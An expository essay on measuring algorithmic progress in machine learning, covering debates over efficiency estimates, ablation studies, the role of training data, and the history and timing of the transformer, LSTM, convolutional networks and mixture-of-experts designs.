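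In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2026), Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of counting them. Using 45 years of data on American firms, they found that the average number of patents per unit of research input is increasing, but the growth that firms achieve after accounting for patents has declined. Asterisk magazine, describing an earlier version of the work, reports that firms produce three times as many breakthrough patents per research dollar as in 1977. A breakthrough patent is one whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones.

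If Fort and colleagues are right, the slowdown in the wider economy may come from firms' difficulty in selling or spreading good ideas. That explanation is weaker for semiconductors, where Bloom and colleagues measured the chips themselves. It is weak for architectures, because researchers can measure a design's efficiency before anyone buys it. But even a count of influential patents can't show whether large ideas are as easy to find as they used to be.

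Besiroglu (2020) applied the method to machine learning. He counted the authors who published in each area and compared their number with progress on benchmarks, including 56 measures in computer vision. Clancy, who reviews innovation research in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, reports that the number of researchers grew but progress did not visibly speed up. This fits the view that improvements in machine learning take more and more work. But benchmark scores combine the effects of architecture, data and computing power, so the study can't show how much harder it has become to find a better architecture.

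## How much past progress came from architecture?

Researchers can separate the effect of architecture from the effects of data and computing power by fitting a statistical model to many published systems, or by running experiments that change one ingredient at a time. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) took the first approach and estimated that better training methods made language models about 22,000 times more efficient by 2023. Researchers who later ran experiments found much smaller gains in small models, and attributed most of the gain in large ones to a single change of architecture.

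### The 22,000-fold estimate

Ho and colleagues collected results for about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on Wikipedia articles or on the Penn Treebank, an older collection of text. They recorded each model's size, training data and publication date. They started from a scaling law with separate terms for size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A, B, α and β are constants. To represent progress, they replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the publication date. If a 2020 model matches a larger 2018 model that saw more text, the fit attributes the saving to the two years between them.

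In Ho and colleagues' preferred fit, the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conference version gives a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. They got the figure of 22,000 by extending the trend from 2014, the year of the earliest model whose training compute they knew, to 2023. They call this extrapolation naive, and their data don't directly show even a 10,000-fold gain.

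The estimate covers much more than architecture. Cleaner training text also makes later models better for their size, and the fit can't separate better data from better use of data. Longer inputs also lower the loss. By a rough calculation, the yearly reduction from longer inputs could be 10% to 60% as large as the reduction the fit attributes to all algorithmic progress.

The fit also assumes that all developers had equally good methods in any given year. Whitfill (2025) objects in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that developers choose how much data to use after seeing how good their methods are. A company with unusually good methods might stop at a modest dataset because it is already ahead. Its model would match rivals' models trained on more data, so extra data would look less useful than it is. The fit would then attribute too much of the improvement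 over the years to better methods.

Controlled experiments give a data exponent β of about 0.37, but the fit gives about 0.04. If this bias explained the whole difference, the estimated growth rate would be about nine times too high. At a ninth of that rate, a 22,000-fold gain would shrink to roughly threefold.

Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could also run the other way, if the companies with the best methods also gather the most data. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the fit returned 93% when better methods were paired with less data, and 16.5% when they were paired with more. Anson Ho, the first author of the disputed estimate, wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that the objection is "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". He still thinks progress has been several-fold a year, because estimates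 made in different ways agree on that.

### Removing one improvement at a time

Experiments avoid this bias because the researcher decides which model gets which method. In one such experiment, called an ablation, Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

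The gains were small:

- Normalizing the numbers (rescaling them to a steady range) before each operation instead of after it gave a gain of 1.87.
- The AdamW optimizer gave a gain of 1.67 over a simpler one.
- A newer way of encoding word positions, called rotary encoding, gave 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple non-linear step inside each layer, gave 1.17.
- The choice of learning-rate schedule, which sets how the size of the weight changes varies during training, made a difference of less than 5%.

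The optimizer and the schedule are not even parts of the architecture.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes made since 2017 predicts a combined gain of 3.55×, but when the researchers reversed all four at once, the difference was only 1.33×. For the whole path from their LSTM to the modern transformer, multiplication predicts 21.7×, and they measured 7.9×. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work far worse than it did in a Model T because the other parts no longer suit it. Reversing one change at a time therefore exaggerates how much that change contributed. The exact figures depend on the method. Individual training runs give combined gains of 2.7× and 5.9× instead of 1.33× and 7.9×, but these are still below the predictions.

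This is a reason to distrust long lists of published improvements. If ten papers each report a 1.3-fold gain, the gains multiply to nearly 14-fold, but a model that used all ten ideas might gain much less.

Some improvements were too hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other research. They allowed a factor of about 3 for better data, about 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens, and 2 for mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. Multiplying these by the measured 7.9 gives about 76, nearly 300 times less than 22,000.

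### A gap that grows with compute

The missing gain could come from improvements that matter more in larger training runs. The transformer's loss falls faster with compute than the LSTM's does, so its advantage grows. Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted lines to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, which they take as the training budget of a notable model in 2023. At that budget, they estimate a total gain of 3,360 over the LSTM, made up of three factors:

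- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early transformers;
- 3.7 from a better balance between model size and training data;
- 2.6 from everything else they included.

These factors multiply, so they are easier to compare as doublings. A gain of 3,360 is 11.7 doublings, and the change from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 8.5 of them, or 72%. The better balance accounts for 16%. The remaining factor of 2.6 includes a factor of 2 from mixture-of-experts models, which leaves only about 1.3 for the other changes since 2017.

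Other estimates of the transformer's gain vary widely. Ho and colleagues estimated a 7.2-fold gain by adding a term for transformers to their fit, but that term lowers the reducible loss by the same percentage at every scale, so it can't represent a difference in exponents. They also cite a comparison by Hernandez and Brown (2020), in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute.

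Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, used figures from the original transformer paper to calculate that the transformer reduced training compute by a factor of 20 to 50. Both ends of that range compare a single transformer with an ensemble, which combines the outputs of several models, so they partly reflect the compute needed to train more than one model.

| Evidence | Transformer's compute-equivalent gain |
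|---|---|
| Statistical fit to published models, at 10^25 FLOP | 7.2 (95% interval 3.3 to 45.7) |
| Published translation results | 20 to 61 |
| Small training runs, at a loss of 5.3 | 7.9 |
| Small training runs, at a loss of 4.4 | 29 |
| Small runs extrapolated to 2017 budgets | about 77 |
| Small runs extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 352 |

The translation results are the best evidence on whether the transformer was a large gain when it appeared, because they come from full-sized systems of the time and need no extrapolation. They put the gain above the tenfold threshold, although the comparisons with ensembles may exaggerate it. The figure of 352 is much less certain.

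Gundlach and colleagues tested how much the total depends on the gap between the two exponents. If the gap were 25% wider or narrower, with the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP held fixed, the total would range from 485 to 35,860. If they instead held the coefficient A fixed, it would range from 17 to 2.16 million, but that also changes the losses at the scales they measured. In both tests, the transformer and the rebalancing still account for most of the gain.

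Their estimates have also changed between versions. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the 2017 gain as about 91, compared with 77 in the latest version. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho discussed an earlier version, reported a total above 20,000 at 10^23 FLOP, and called the extrapolation across five orders of magnitude heroic.

The LSTM might also be a weak baseline. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for both architectures and checked that a two-layer LSTM did worse than a single-layer one. But the field spent years learning how to scale transformers, and the researchers found very little work on scaling LSTMs. Better methods for scaling LSTMs could narrow the gap. Training on longer sequences could widen it, because the researchers used only 128 tokens and transformers may benefit more than recurrent networks from longer sequences.

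Researchers disagree about whether architecture affects the scaling exponent. Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers also scaled better than LSTMs on speech. But Gundlach and colleagues cite Hestness and colleagues (2017) and Bansal and colleagues (2022), who found little difference in exponents between architectures. Training well-tuned LSTMs with a thousand times more compute could settle much of this disagreement.

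### The balance between size and data

The second-largest step in the total is Chinchilla scaling, which changed how developers divide a fixed compute budget between model size and training text, not the architecture. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most extra compute into size, so that model size grows as C^0.73 and the amount of text only as C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained the model called Chinchilla, found that the two should grow at about the same rate.

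Under the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with 1.3×10^22 FLOP would train a model with about 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens if they followed Kaplan's rule, and one with about 6 billion parameters on 370 billion tokens if they followed the Chinchilla rule. Switching to the Chinchilla rule gives a gain of 3.7 times at this scale, and the gain grows with the amount of compute. Ho and colleagues calculate a gain of 1.75 times for a model the size of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, and 4 times for one the size of Google's much larger PaLM.

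These figures assume that developers followed Kaplan's rule, though for many models it is uncertain whether they did. But GPT-3 and PaLM were trained on about 1.7 and 1.4 tokens per parameter, which is close to the ratio the rule gives.

The correction needed no new kind of network and was valuable to anyone who trained large models, yet the mistaken rule lasted two years in a field full of researchers. Byrnes offers two explanations in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026): the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and finding it took a series of expensive runs. On this account, researchers found the improvement soon after it became important, which is roughly what the argument from competition implies.

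### Progress against which baseline?

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale, which makes progress since 2017 hard to measure. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger transformers that improves rapidly when measured against LSTMs but keeps a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers, which comes from its mixture-of-experts layers. Byrnes describes the same problem with an imaginary history in which developers only make the transformer bigger after 2018. Its advantage over the LSTM would keep growing, and he argues that the method of Ho and colleagues would count this as progress in algorithms.

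Ho and colleagues found that progress did not slow after the transformer's release. They took this as evidence against the view that the transformer was the one big step and later ideas were minor, because progress should then have slowed. But if the transformer's advantage grows with compute, measured progress could continue at the same rate without any major new ideas.

The growing gap between transformers and LSTMs can't explain all the progress, because later transformers also beat earlier ones. Ho and colleagues estimated how much compute later models needed to match three particular transformers, and found that it halved every 6 to 15 months. They don't rely on these estimates, since they had few models to compare. Still, the comparison doesn't involve LSTMs, so something else must have improved.

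### Better data or better models?

Much of the progress came from better training text. In September 2026, two researchers published an experiment that separated the effect of data from the effect of model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published model recipe and one public text collection, then trained models on combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP. Losses on different texts aren't comparable, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

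At the largest budget, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. (The Chinchilla gain is also 3.7, by coincidence.) The recipes differ in their optimizers, starting weights and learning rates as well as their architectures, so the gain from architecture alone was probably smaller. Together, the newest text and recipe improved on the oldest pair by a factor of 1.57 a year, which compounds to about 15 over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains gives 44, which overstates the combined gain, as in the ablations.

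The researchers warn that the balance could be different in large models. A small model has little capacity, so the text it learns from matters a great deal, whereas a large one can absorb text of mixed quality. Many changes to model design are also meant to stop large training runs from failing or to handle long inputs, and a small test doesn't measure those benefits. The choice of benchmarks also affects the results. One collection of training text, the Pile, did worse than the older text it was meant to improve on, perhaps because its medical papers, computer code and legal opinions help little with general questions in English.

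All the recipes in this experiment are transformers, so the result is compatible with one enormous gain from architecture in 2017, when the transformer was introduced. It suggests that data contributed more than design after that, but the rate of progress in design remains uncertain. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.6 a year when data and model size are fixed. Over six years, that would be a gain of about 17 times instead of 3.7 times.

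In Epoch AI's newsletter, Ho also concludes that data explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. He credits the best argument to researcher Beren Millidge, who points out that developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed text, often written by other models and tailored to the tasks they want a model to do. Ho notes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, have fairly similar architectures. If efficiency had grown tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient, and a gain that large is hard to attribute to the differences in architecture.

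Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both played important roles, but he isn't sure that either fully accounts for the numbers. He leans towards data as the explanation for the most recent year's progress, because models improved a lot without much growth in training compute.

Byrnes divides algorithmic progress into five kinds: improvements to the learning algorithm, ways to handle long inputs, adjustments for particular hardware, better data, and new abilities that don't count as efficiency, such as learning from human feedback. He guesses that the first kind has produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, apart from the transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

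As a check, Byrnes considers nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of tests. Nanochat cost $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. He suggests that the difference could come from multiplying a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from hardware adjustments and 8 from better data. This breakdown is only a plausible guess, and Byrnes says he has no experience training language models.

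Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gives a very different picture. In a 2025 essay that Byrnes quotes, he wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds improvements, which are mostly small but occasionally worth about a factor of 10. He guessed that together they amounted to a factor of about 4 a year. If some of the large ones are architectures, the public record is missing large gains from architecture.

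Byrnes suspects double-counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and the share of their computing power that it uses falls from 60% to 40%. If its engineers get the share back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain, although the only lasting change is that it has more chips. Amodei knows far more about training these models than Byrnes does, but outsiders can't check his claim, and he didn't say how many of the large improvements were architectural.

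### One large step and many small ones

The published record since 2017 fits the argument that the large gains have already been found. Thousands of researchers have tried to improve the transformer, and none of the individual changes in the ablations produced a twofold gain. Mixture-of-experts is the most important possible exception. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that it gives about a sevenfold gain, based on one model's training speed, but Gundlach and colleagues reviewed several comparisons and estimated a twofold gain at most. Both estimates are below the tenfold threshold.

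Ho draws the same conclusion in Epoch AI's newsletter. He guesses that new methods with very large gains are hard to find, because otherwise researchers would have found them already.

But if the extrapolation is roughly right, one architecture supplied more than twice as many doublings as all the other counted improvements combined. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that rare changes of architecture separate long periods of refinement, and that future progress may also depend on fundamentally new designs. A single case can't show how often such changes happen, but it makes a heavy-tailed distribution of gains more plausible.

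Byrnes offers a way to reconcile the two. He thinks researchers quickly get close to the best performance that a given approach allows, and that this is little evidence of what a different approach could do. The history of the LSTM supports him. By 2016, Greff and colleagues had tested many variations on it and found that most helped little, but the transformer, introduced in 2017, showed that a different architecture could still bring substantial gains.

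## Why did the transformer appear only in 2017?

The transformer is the largest gain from architecture in the published record, so its history is a good test of how quickly a crowded field finds large gains. A small team at Google built it to make translation systems train faster, mostly from parts that other researchers had published in the previous three years, so it came soon after those parts were available. But in 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-inventor of the LSTM, had already described a network that computes a simplified form of attention.

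### The ingredients

In 2014, a typical neural translation system had two recurrent networks. One compressed the source sentence into a single vector, and the other wrote the translation from that vector. The vector was the same size for a sentence of five words or fifty, so these systems translated long sentences badly. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) gave the second network access to the whole source sentence. Before writing each word, the system scored every source position for relevance. A softmax function then turned the scores into the weights of an average, as in a transformer's attention layer. This raised the BLEU score for English–French translation from 17.8 to 26.8, on a scale from 0 to 100 that measures how closely the wording matches a human translation. Both networks were still recurrent, so they had to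 process the words in order.

Residual connections came from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) used them to train networks of up to 152 layers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The transformer has a residual connection around each of its 30 sub-layers.

Layer normalization rescales the numbers in a layer using statistics from a single training example. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) presented it partly as a way to train recurrent networks faster, since the existing method, batch normalization, was hard to apply to them. In February 2017, the survey *On the Origin of Deep Learning* judged that layer normalization had not become as influential as batch normalization. The transformer, published four months later, used layer normalization as a standard component.

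*A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh et al., 2016) showed that attention could work without recurrence. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, as "Bob is awake" follows from a sentence saying he can't sleep. The network uses attention to match words across the two sentences, compares the matched pieces separately, and adds up the results. It ignores word order and can make all the comparisons in parallel. It got 86.3% of the answers right, the same as an LSTM with attention that had nine times as many parameters. Letting the words within each sentence attend to one another, an idea from earlier work in 2016, raised the score to 86.8%.

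Attention among the positions of one text is called self-attention, so a network with self-attention and no recurrence existed a year before the transformer. But that network only sorted pairs of sentences into three categories. Vaswani and colleagues stacked many layers of self-attention and used them to write text. They also introduced multi-head attention, which runs several smaller attention operations side by side, so a position can gather different kinds of information from different places. With one head instead of eight, their base model scored 0.9 BLEU lower. Other choices mattered less. For example, replacing their formula for encoding word positions with learned vectors barely changed the score.

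### How the team arrived at it

Jakob Uszkoreit, who co-authored the papers on both the 2016 network and the transformer, told Ars Technica (2024) that his main contribution was to propose replacing recurrence with self-attention. He thought this could be more efficient and therefore more effective.

The efficiency comes from the way graphics chips work. Noam Shazeer, another co-author, explains in The Batch's *AI Transformed* that these chips do arithmetic quickly but move data slowly. A chip that multiplies one vector by a matrix of weights spends 99% of its time reading the weights from memory. To be efficient, it has to process many vectors each time it reads the weights. An LSTM can do this only by working on many separate texts at once, which fills up the memory and limits the size of the model. A transformer can instead process all the positions in one text together.

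Uszkoreit began to consider self-attention around 2014. After the 2016 paper, he wanted to try it on larger tasks, but his co-authors preferred to put what they already had into Google's products. Some colleagues doubted that self-attention would work, and so did his father, a well-known computational linguist. Uszkoreit eventually recruited Illia Polosukhin and Ashish Vaswani, and others joined them.

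The team's early versions matched the best alternatives to LSTMs but did not beat LSTMs. In 2017, Shazeer happened to overhear some of the team talking in a corridor. He joined them and wrote his own version of the code, which worked much better. The team spent the following weeks adding and removing components to see which ones helped. Uszkoreit later said that ideas like self-attention need very careful implementation before they show any sign of working. A competent group could easily have tested the idea in 2016, found no improvement and dropped it.

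Google's size did not obviously help. Several former employees told Bloomberg Opinion (2023) that researchers at the time needed approval from multiple layers of management for their ideas.

### The original results

Vaswani and colleagues trained two sizes of transformer on one machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. The base model took 12 hours and the big one three and a half days. They compared both with the best published systems:

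| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 |
| LSTM with mixture-of-experts layers | 26.03 | 40.56 |
| Best ensemble of several models | 26.36 | 41.29 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 |

The German result is the clearer success, because even the base model beat every earlier system. On French, the base model scored below competing systems, and the big model's score differs between versions of the paper by Vaswani and colleagues. The conference version gives 41.0, which is below the best ensemble. A later version gives 41.8 in its abstract and results table but still has 41.0 in its text.

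Shazeer was also the first author of the mixture-of-experts system, which had the best earlier single-model score in both languages. He therefore helped replace a design he had recently improved.

### How much the team foresaw

The team expected the transformer to be useful beyond translation. They tested it on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence, and with little adaptation it beat all but one of the earlier systems. The paper ends with plans to try images, audio and video. By August 2017, they had started on images and video (Uszkoreit, 2017, *Transformer*). Shazeer went further and suggested that Google abandon its search index and train a huge transformer instead, an idea that even his co-author Łukasz Kaiser thought was ridiculous.

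The transformer's inventors did not foresee all of what followed. Ars Technica reports that Uszkoreit's team had high hopes but did not quite anticipate the transformer's role in products like ChatGPT. Shazeer told The Batch that he had been pleasantly surprised by transfer learning, the practice of training one model at great expense and then cheaply adapting it to many tasks. He said it really took off with BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. Today's language models depend on transfer learning, which the original translation experiments did not test.

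Shazeer also told Fortune (2024) that the paper came out "to crickets". But at a conference that December, researchers crowded around the team's poster for four hours, until security staff told them to leave. OpenAI soon used the transformer in its first GPT models.

The team behind the transformer deliberately set out to replace recurrence, and they succeeded. They wanted a faster and better translation system, but most of the transformer's value turned out to be outside translation.

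### How late was it?

The transformer paper appeared in June 2017. The gaps between its ingredients and the finished design are short:

| Ingredient | Date | Months before the transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation | September 2014 | 33 |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | 18 |
| Attention without recurrence | June 2016 | 12 |
| Layer normalization | July 2016 | 11 |
| Multi-head self-attention | June 2017 | 0 |

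If the transformer needed all of these parts, nobody could have built it before July 2016, and the delay was less than a year. If a decent version would have worked without layer normalization, the delay was a year. If its inventors also didn't need to see attention work without recurrence first, the delay was 18 months. The longest defensible delay from this table is 33 months, if attention was the only idea that mattered.

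Researchers in a growing field can do a lot of searching even in 33 months. If work on neural networks doubled every four years, the illustrative rate used earlier, researchers did about 38% of all the work up to June 2017 in those 33 months. Attention was a published and successful method throughout, but most people who used it attached it to a recurrent network.

### The fast-weight networks of 1991

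According to akmaier's *Five Months in Munich*, Schmidhuber presents his 1991 network as the "first kind of Transformer", which would make the delay much longer. Schmidhuber also traces residual connections to work from 1991, through the LSTM and the highway networks that he and two colleagues published in May 2015, seven months before the residual network paper by He and colleagues.

In the 1991 design, called a fast weight programmer, a slow network changes the weights of a fast network with every input, so the fast weights serve as a short-term memory. The slow network's own weights stay the same after training. *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers* describes such designs as recurrent networks whose memory is a matrix instead of a vector.

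In modern terms, the slow network turns each input into a key k and a value v, and stores the pair by adding to the matrix of fast weights, W:

W(i) = W(i−1) + v(i) ⊗ k(i)

Here i is the position in the sequence, and v ⊗ k is a table of every number in v multiplied by every number in k. The network looks something up by multiplying W(i) by a query q(i).

Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show how this relates to attention. Suppose an attention layer skips the softmax and uses the raw match scores as its weights. Its output at position i is then the sum of every value so far, each multiplied by the match between its key and the current query. Rearranging the brackets gives

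Σ v(j)·(k(j)·q(i)) = (Σ v(j) ⊗ k(j))·q(i) = W(i)·q(i)

where j runs over the positions from 1 to i. The left side keeps every key and value and compares the query with each key. The right side keeps only a running total, which is the matrix of fast weights. The two sides always give the same output, so attention without softmax is a fast weight programmer. Schmidhuber has an obvious interest in this result, but anyone can check the algebra. Schlag and colleagues also credit a 2016 paper by other researchers with pointing out a link between fast weights and attention.

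The correspondence is partial. The 1991 network used the input itself as the query, while a transformer computes a separate query from the input. The 1991 network also passed the updated matrix through an activation function. The most important difference is that a transformer applies a softmax to its attention scores, and the 1991 network had no such step.

Suppose the memory holds three pairs: key (1, 0) with value 3, key (0, 1) with value 5, and key (0.7, 0.7) with value 10. A query of (1, 0) matches the first key exactly, so the ideal answer is 3. Without softmax, the answer is 3×1 + 5×0 + 10×0.7 = 10, because the third key overlaps with the first. Lengthening the query to (10, 0) makes the answer ten times larger. With softmax, the query (10, 0) puts about 95% of the weight on the first value and 5% on the third, so the answer is about 3.3.

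Fast weights avoid this interference only if no two keys overlap. Schlag and colleagues point out that a memory whose keys have d numbers can hold at most d non-overlapping keys. The original transformer's keys have 64 numbers per head, so without softmax each head could store at most 64 key-value pairs without interference. A transformer with softmax stores every key and value separately, so its memory grows with the text.

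Schmidhuber is therefore right that he published a close relative of attention 26 years before the transformer. But that relative is a single operation, and the transformer also has the softmax, multiple heads, feed-forward layers and a deep stack held together by residual connections and normalization. Vaswani and colleagues cite the LSTM but none of the fast-weight papers, so they probably reached their design by another route. The record shows only that one of the transformer's main ideas was available for decades.

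### Would an earlier discovery have paid?

A delay matters to the argument from competition only if people could have profited from the idea sooner. The hardware of 2014 was good enough to train a transformer for translation. Vaswani and colleagues estimate that each of their P100 GPUs sustained 9.5 trillion operations a second, against 3.7 trillion for the K40, which Nvidia released in 2013. At those speeds, eight K40s would have trained the base transformer in about 31 hours and the big one in nine days, ignoring differences in memory. Bahdanau and colleagues spent about five days training each of their models in 2014, so training a transformer was feasible then.

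The data existed too. Both teams took their training text from a collection released for a 2014 translation competition and tested English–French translation on the same news articles. The base transformer scored 38.1, compared with 28.5 for Bahdanau and colleagues' best system and 33.3 for a conventional system without neural networks.

A transformer built in 2014 would have beaten the 2014 system by less than these figures suggest. That system had a vocabulary of only 30,000 words in each language, and it scored 36.2 on sentences without unknown words. Vaswani and colleagues avoided this limit by splitting rare words into pieces, a method that researchers began using in neural translation in 2015. Still, a 2014 transformer would probably have been among the best translation systems in the world.

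In 1991, the transformer would have been almost useless for machine translation. The base model in "Attention Is All You Need" took about 3.3×10^18 operations to train. A workstation doing ten million operations a second, a reasonable speed for the time, would have needed about 10,000 years. One of the fastest supercomputers, at roughly ten billion a second, would have needed ten years. Much of the training text came from web pages that did not exist yet. Researchers could have trained much smaller transformers, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the transformer's advantage over recurrent networks is smaller when less compute is used.

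So the field lost little by neglecting fast weights in the 1990s. The delay began to matter around 2013 or 2014, when fast graphics chips and large collections of text made the transformer practical, and it lasted about three years from then.

### What each side can take from the case

Three years is short, and other researchers were close behind. Vaswani and colleagues list three earlier convolutional networks that also tried to avoid step-by-step processing. One was by Kaiser, one of those colleagues, who in 2016 was asking whether a different mechanism could replace attention. Another, ConvS2S, came out a month before the transformer. If the Google team had never formed, someone else would probably have removed recurrence within a few years. This supports the view that many competing researchers don't miss a large, usable gain for long.

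The critics' best evidence is that nobody was looking for what the transformer turned out to be. The argument from competition assumes that researchers search where the value is, but they can only pursue value they can see. Better translation was valuable enough to justify the search that produced the transformer, and that search happened to lead to a much larger gain. An equally good design with no early benefit on a popular task might have attracted very few researchers. The transformer team's early results also suggest that researchers can try a good idea without recognizing it.

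The transformer is also a biased example, because people can measure the delay only for designs that someone eventually found. If a better architecture has been practical since 2014 but nobody has built it, its delay is already more than a decade and is missing from the evidence.

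## Why did some architectures win decades after they were invented?

Researchers published fast weights decades before anyone got much use out of them. Convolutional networks, the LSTM and mixture-of-experts layers have similar histories.

| Design | First paper | Result that brought it back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 1980 | Image recognition, 2012 | 32 years |
| LSTM | 1997 | Speech and translation, 2013–2014 | 16–17 years |
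| Mixture of experts | 1991 | Language modelling and translation, 2017 | 26 years |
| Fast weights | 1991 | Linear attention, 2020–2021 | 29–30 years |
| Delta rule | 1960 | DeltaNet, 2021 | 61 years |

The designs were usable but unused for less time than these gaps suggest. In most cases, the early version lacked something important, or no computer of the time could run it at a useful size.

### Convolutional networks

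Convolutional networks go back to *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), a model of the visual system that alternated two types of layer. In one, each group of cells detects a single feature, such as a corner, and all the cells in the group have the same connections at different positions. A modern convolutional layer shares its weights in the same way. In the other, a cell responds if any of several neighbouring detectors responds, so a small shift in the image makes little difference.

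The neocognitron learned without labels. When an image appeared, the most active cells strengthened their connections, and the other cells in their groups copied the changes. After Fukushima showed it each of five digits 20 times on a 16×16 pixel grid, it could recognize the digits even when they were shifted or distorted. With ten digits, it worked only if he chose the settings and presented the images carefully. He expected more groups of cells to help, but his computer didn't have enough memory for him to test this.

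In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989) trained a convolutional network with backpropagation, which calculates how each weight affects the network's errors on labelled examples so that training can adjust all the weights together. The network misread 1% of handwritten postal digits when it could leave about 9% unclassified. Convolutional networks therefore already worked well, but only on tiny images.

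Success in a competition to sort photographs into 1,000 categories brought convolutional networks to the whole field. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reported an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. An answer counted as wrong if the correct label was not among the program's five best guesses. The winning entry, now known as AlexNet, averaged the predictions of seven networks, two of which had also trained on a much larger set of photographs. A single network got 18.2%, which would still have won easily.

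AlexNet had 60 million parameters and was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, when most earlier collections had tens of thousands of images. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards and, based on the layer sizes, about 4.7×10^17 operations. A workstation from around 1990, doing ten million operations a second, would have needed about 1,500 years.

Newer training techniques helped too. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. In a smaller test, a network with these units reached a given training error six times faster than one with an older activation function. Without dropout, AlexNet overfitted badly: it fitted its training photographs too closely and did worse on new ones.

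A 2022 experiment gives some idea of how much these techniques helped on their own. A programmer rebuilt the small network that LeCun and colleagues described in *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989) and tested it on 2,007 digits. The rebuilt network made 82 mistakes. With modern training methods and rectified linear units, it made 32, though with these changes training would have taken about 12 days on the original workstation instead of three. Using seven times as many training images, without the modern methods, cut the mistakes to 54. So researchers in 1989 could have built a much better digit reader if they had known the right techniques, but none of them would have made AlexNet practical to train.

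Neglect also contributed to the delay. In an introduction to a 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues recall that a leading computer-vision conference had rejected a paper by LeCun and others because it used neural networks. They add that many researchers had wrongly concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from random starting weights. They give much of the credit to those who spent years developing convolutional networks, but call the collection of labelled photographs the essential missing ingredient.

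That collection appeared in 2009, and the graphics cards came out in late 2010. Once both existed, AlexNet followed in only about two years.

### The LSTM

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published the LSTM in 1997. Earlier recurrent networks had trouble learning from distant events because the training signal faded as it passed back through many steps. The LSTM's memory cell gave the signal a path it could follow without fading away. The original version had no forget gate, so the network had no way to clear the cell. Felix Gers and colleagues added one in 2000, and the core of the design changed little afterwards.

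The LSTM became a leading design more than a decade after it was invented. In 2013, Alex Graves and two colleagues used several stacked LSTM layers to set a record on a standard speech-recognition test. In 2014, a team at Google showed that LSTMs could translate English into French better than a conventional system without neural networks. By 2016, Google was using LSTMs in its speech recognition and its translation service.

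A lack of compute and data explains much of the delay. The best LSTM language model before 2017 learned from about 829 million words of news. Its training took 59 hours on 32 graphics cards, or about 7×10^18 operations, according to figures in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017). The world's fastest supercomputer in 1997, at about a trillion operations a second, would have needed nearly three months for the same training. Few people would have given an unproven language model a whole supercomputer for that long.

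Speech recognition also needed a companion technique. A transcript gives the words of a recording but not when each sound occurs, and early networks needed those times for training. In 2006, Graves and others introduced connectionist temporal classification, a training method that doesn't require the times.

The LSTM had a short reign after its long wait. It led language processing for only a few years before the transformer replaced it.

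### Mixture of experts

A mixture of experts contains several smaller networks, called experts, and a router (or gating network) that sets how much each expert contributes to the output. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan and two colleagues introduced the idea in 1991. In early versions, the mixture was usually the whole model. The router that Jordan and Jacobs described in 1994 gave every expert some weight, so every expert had to run for every input, and adding experts increased the amount of computation.

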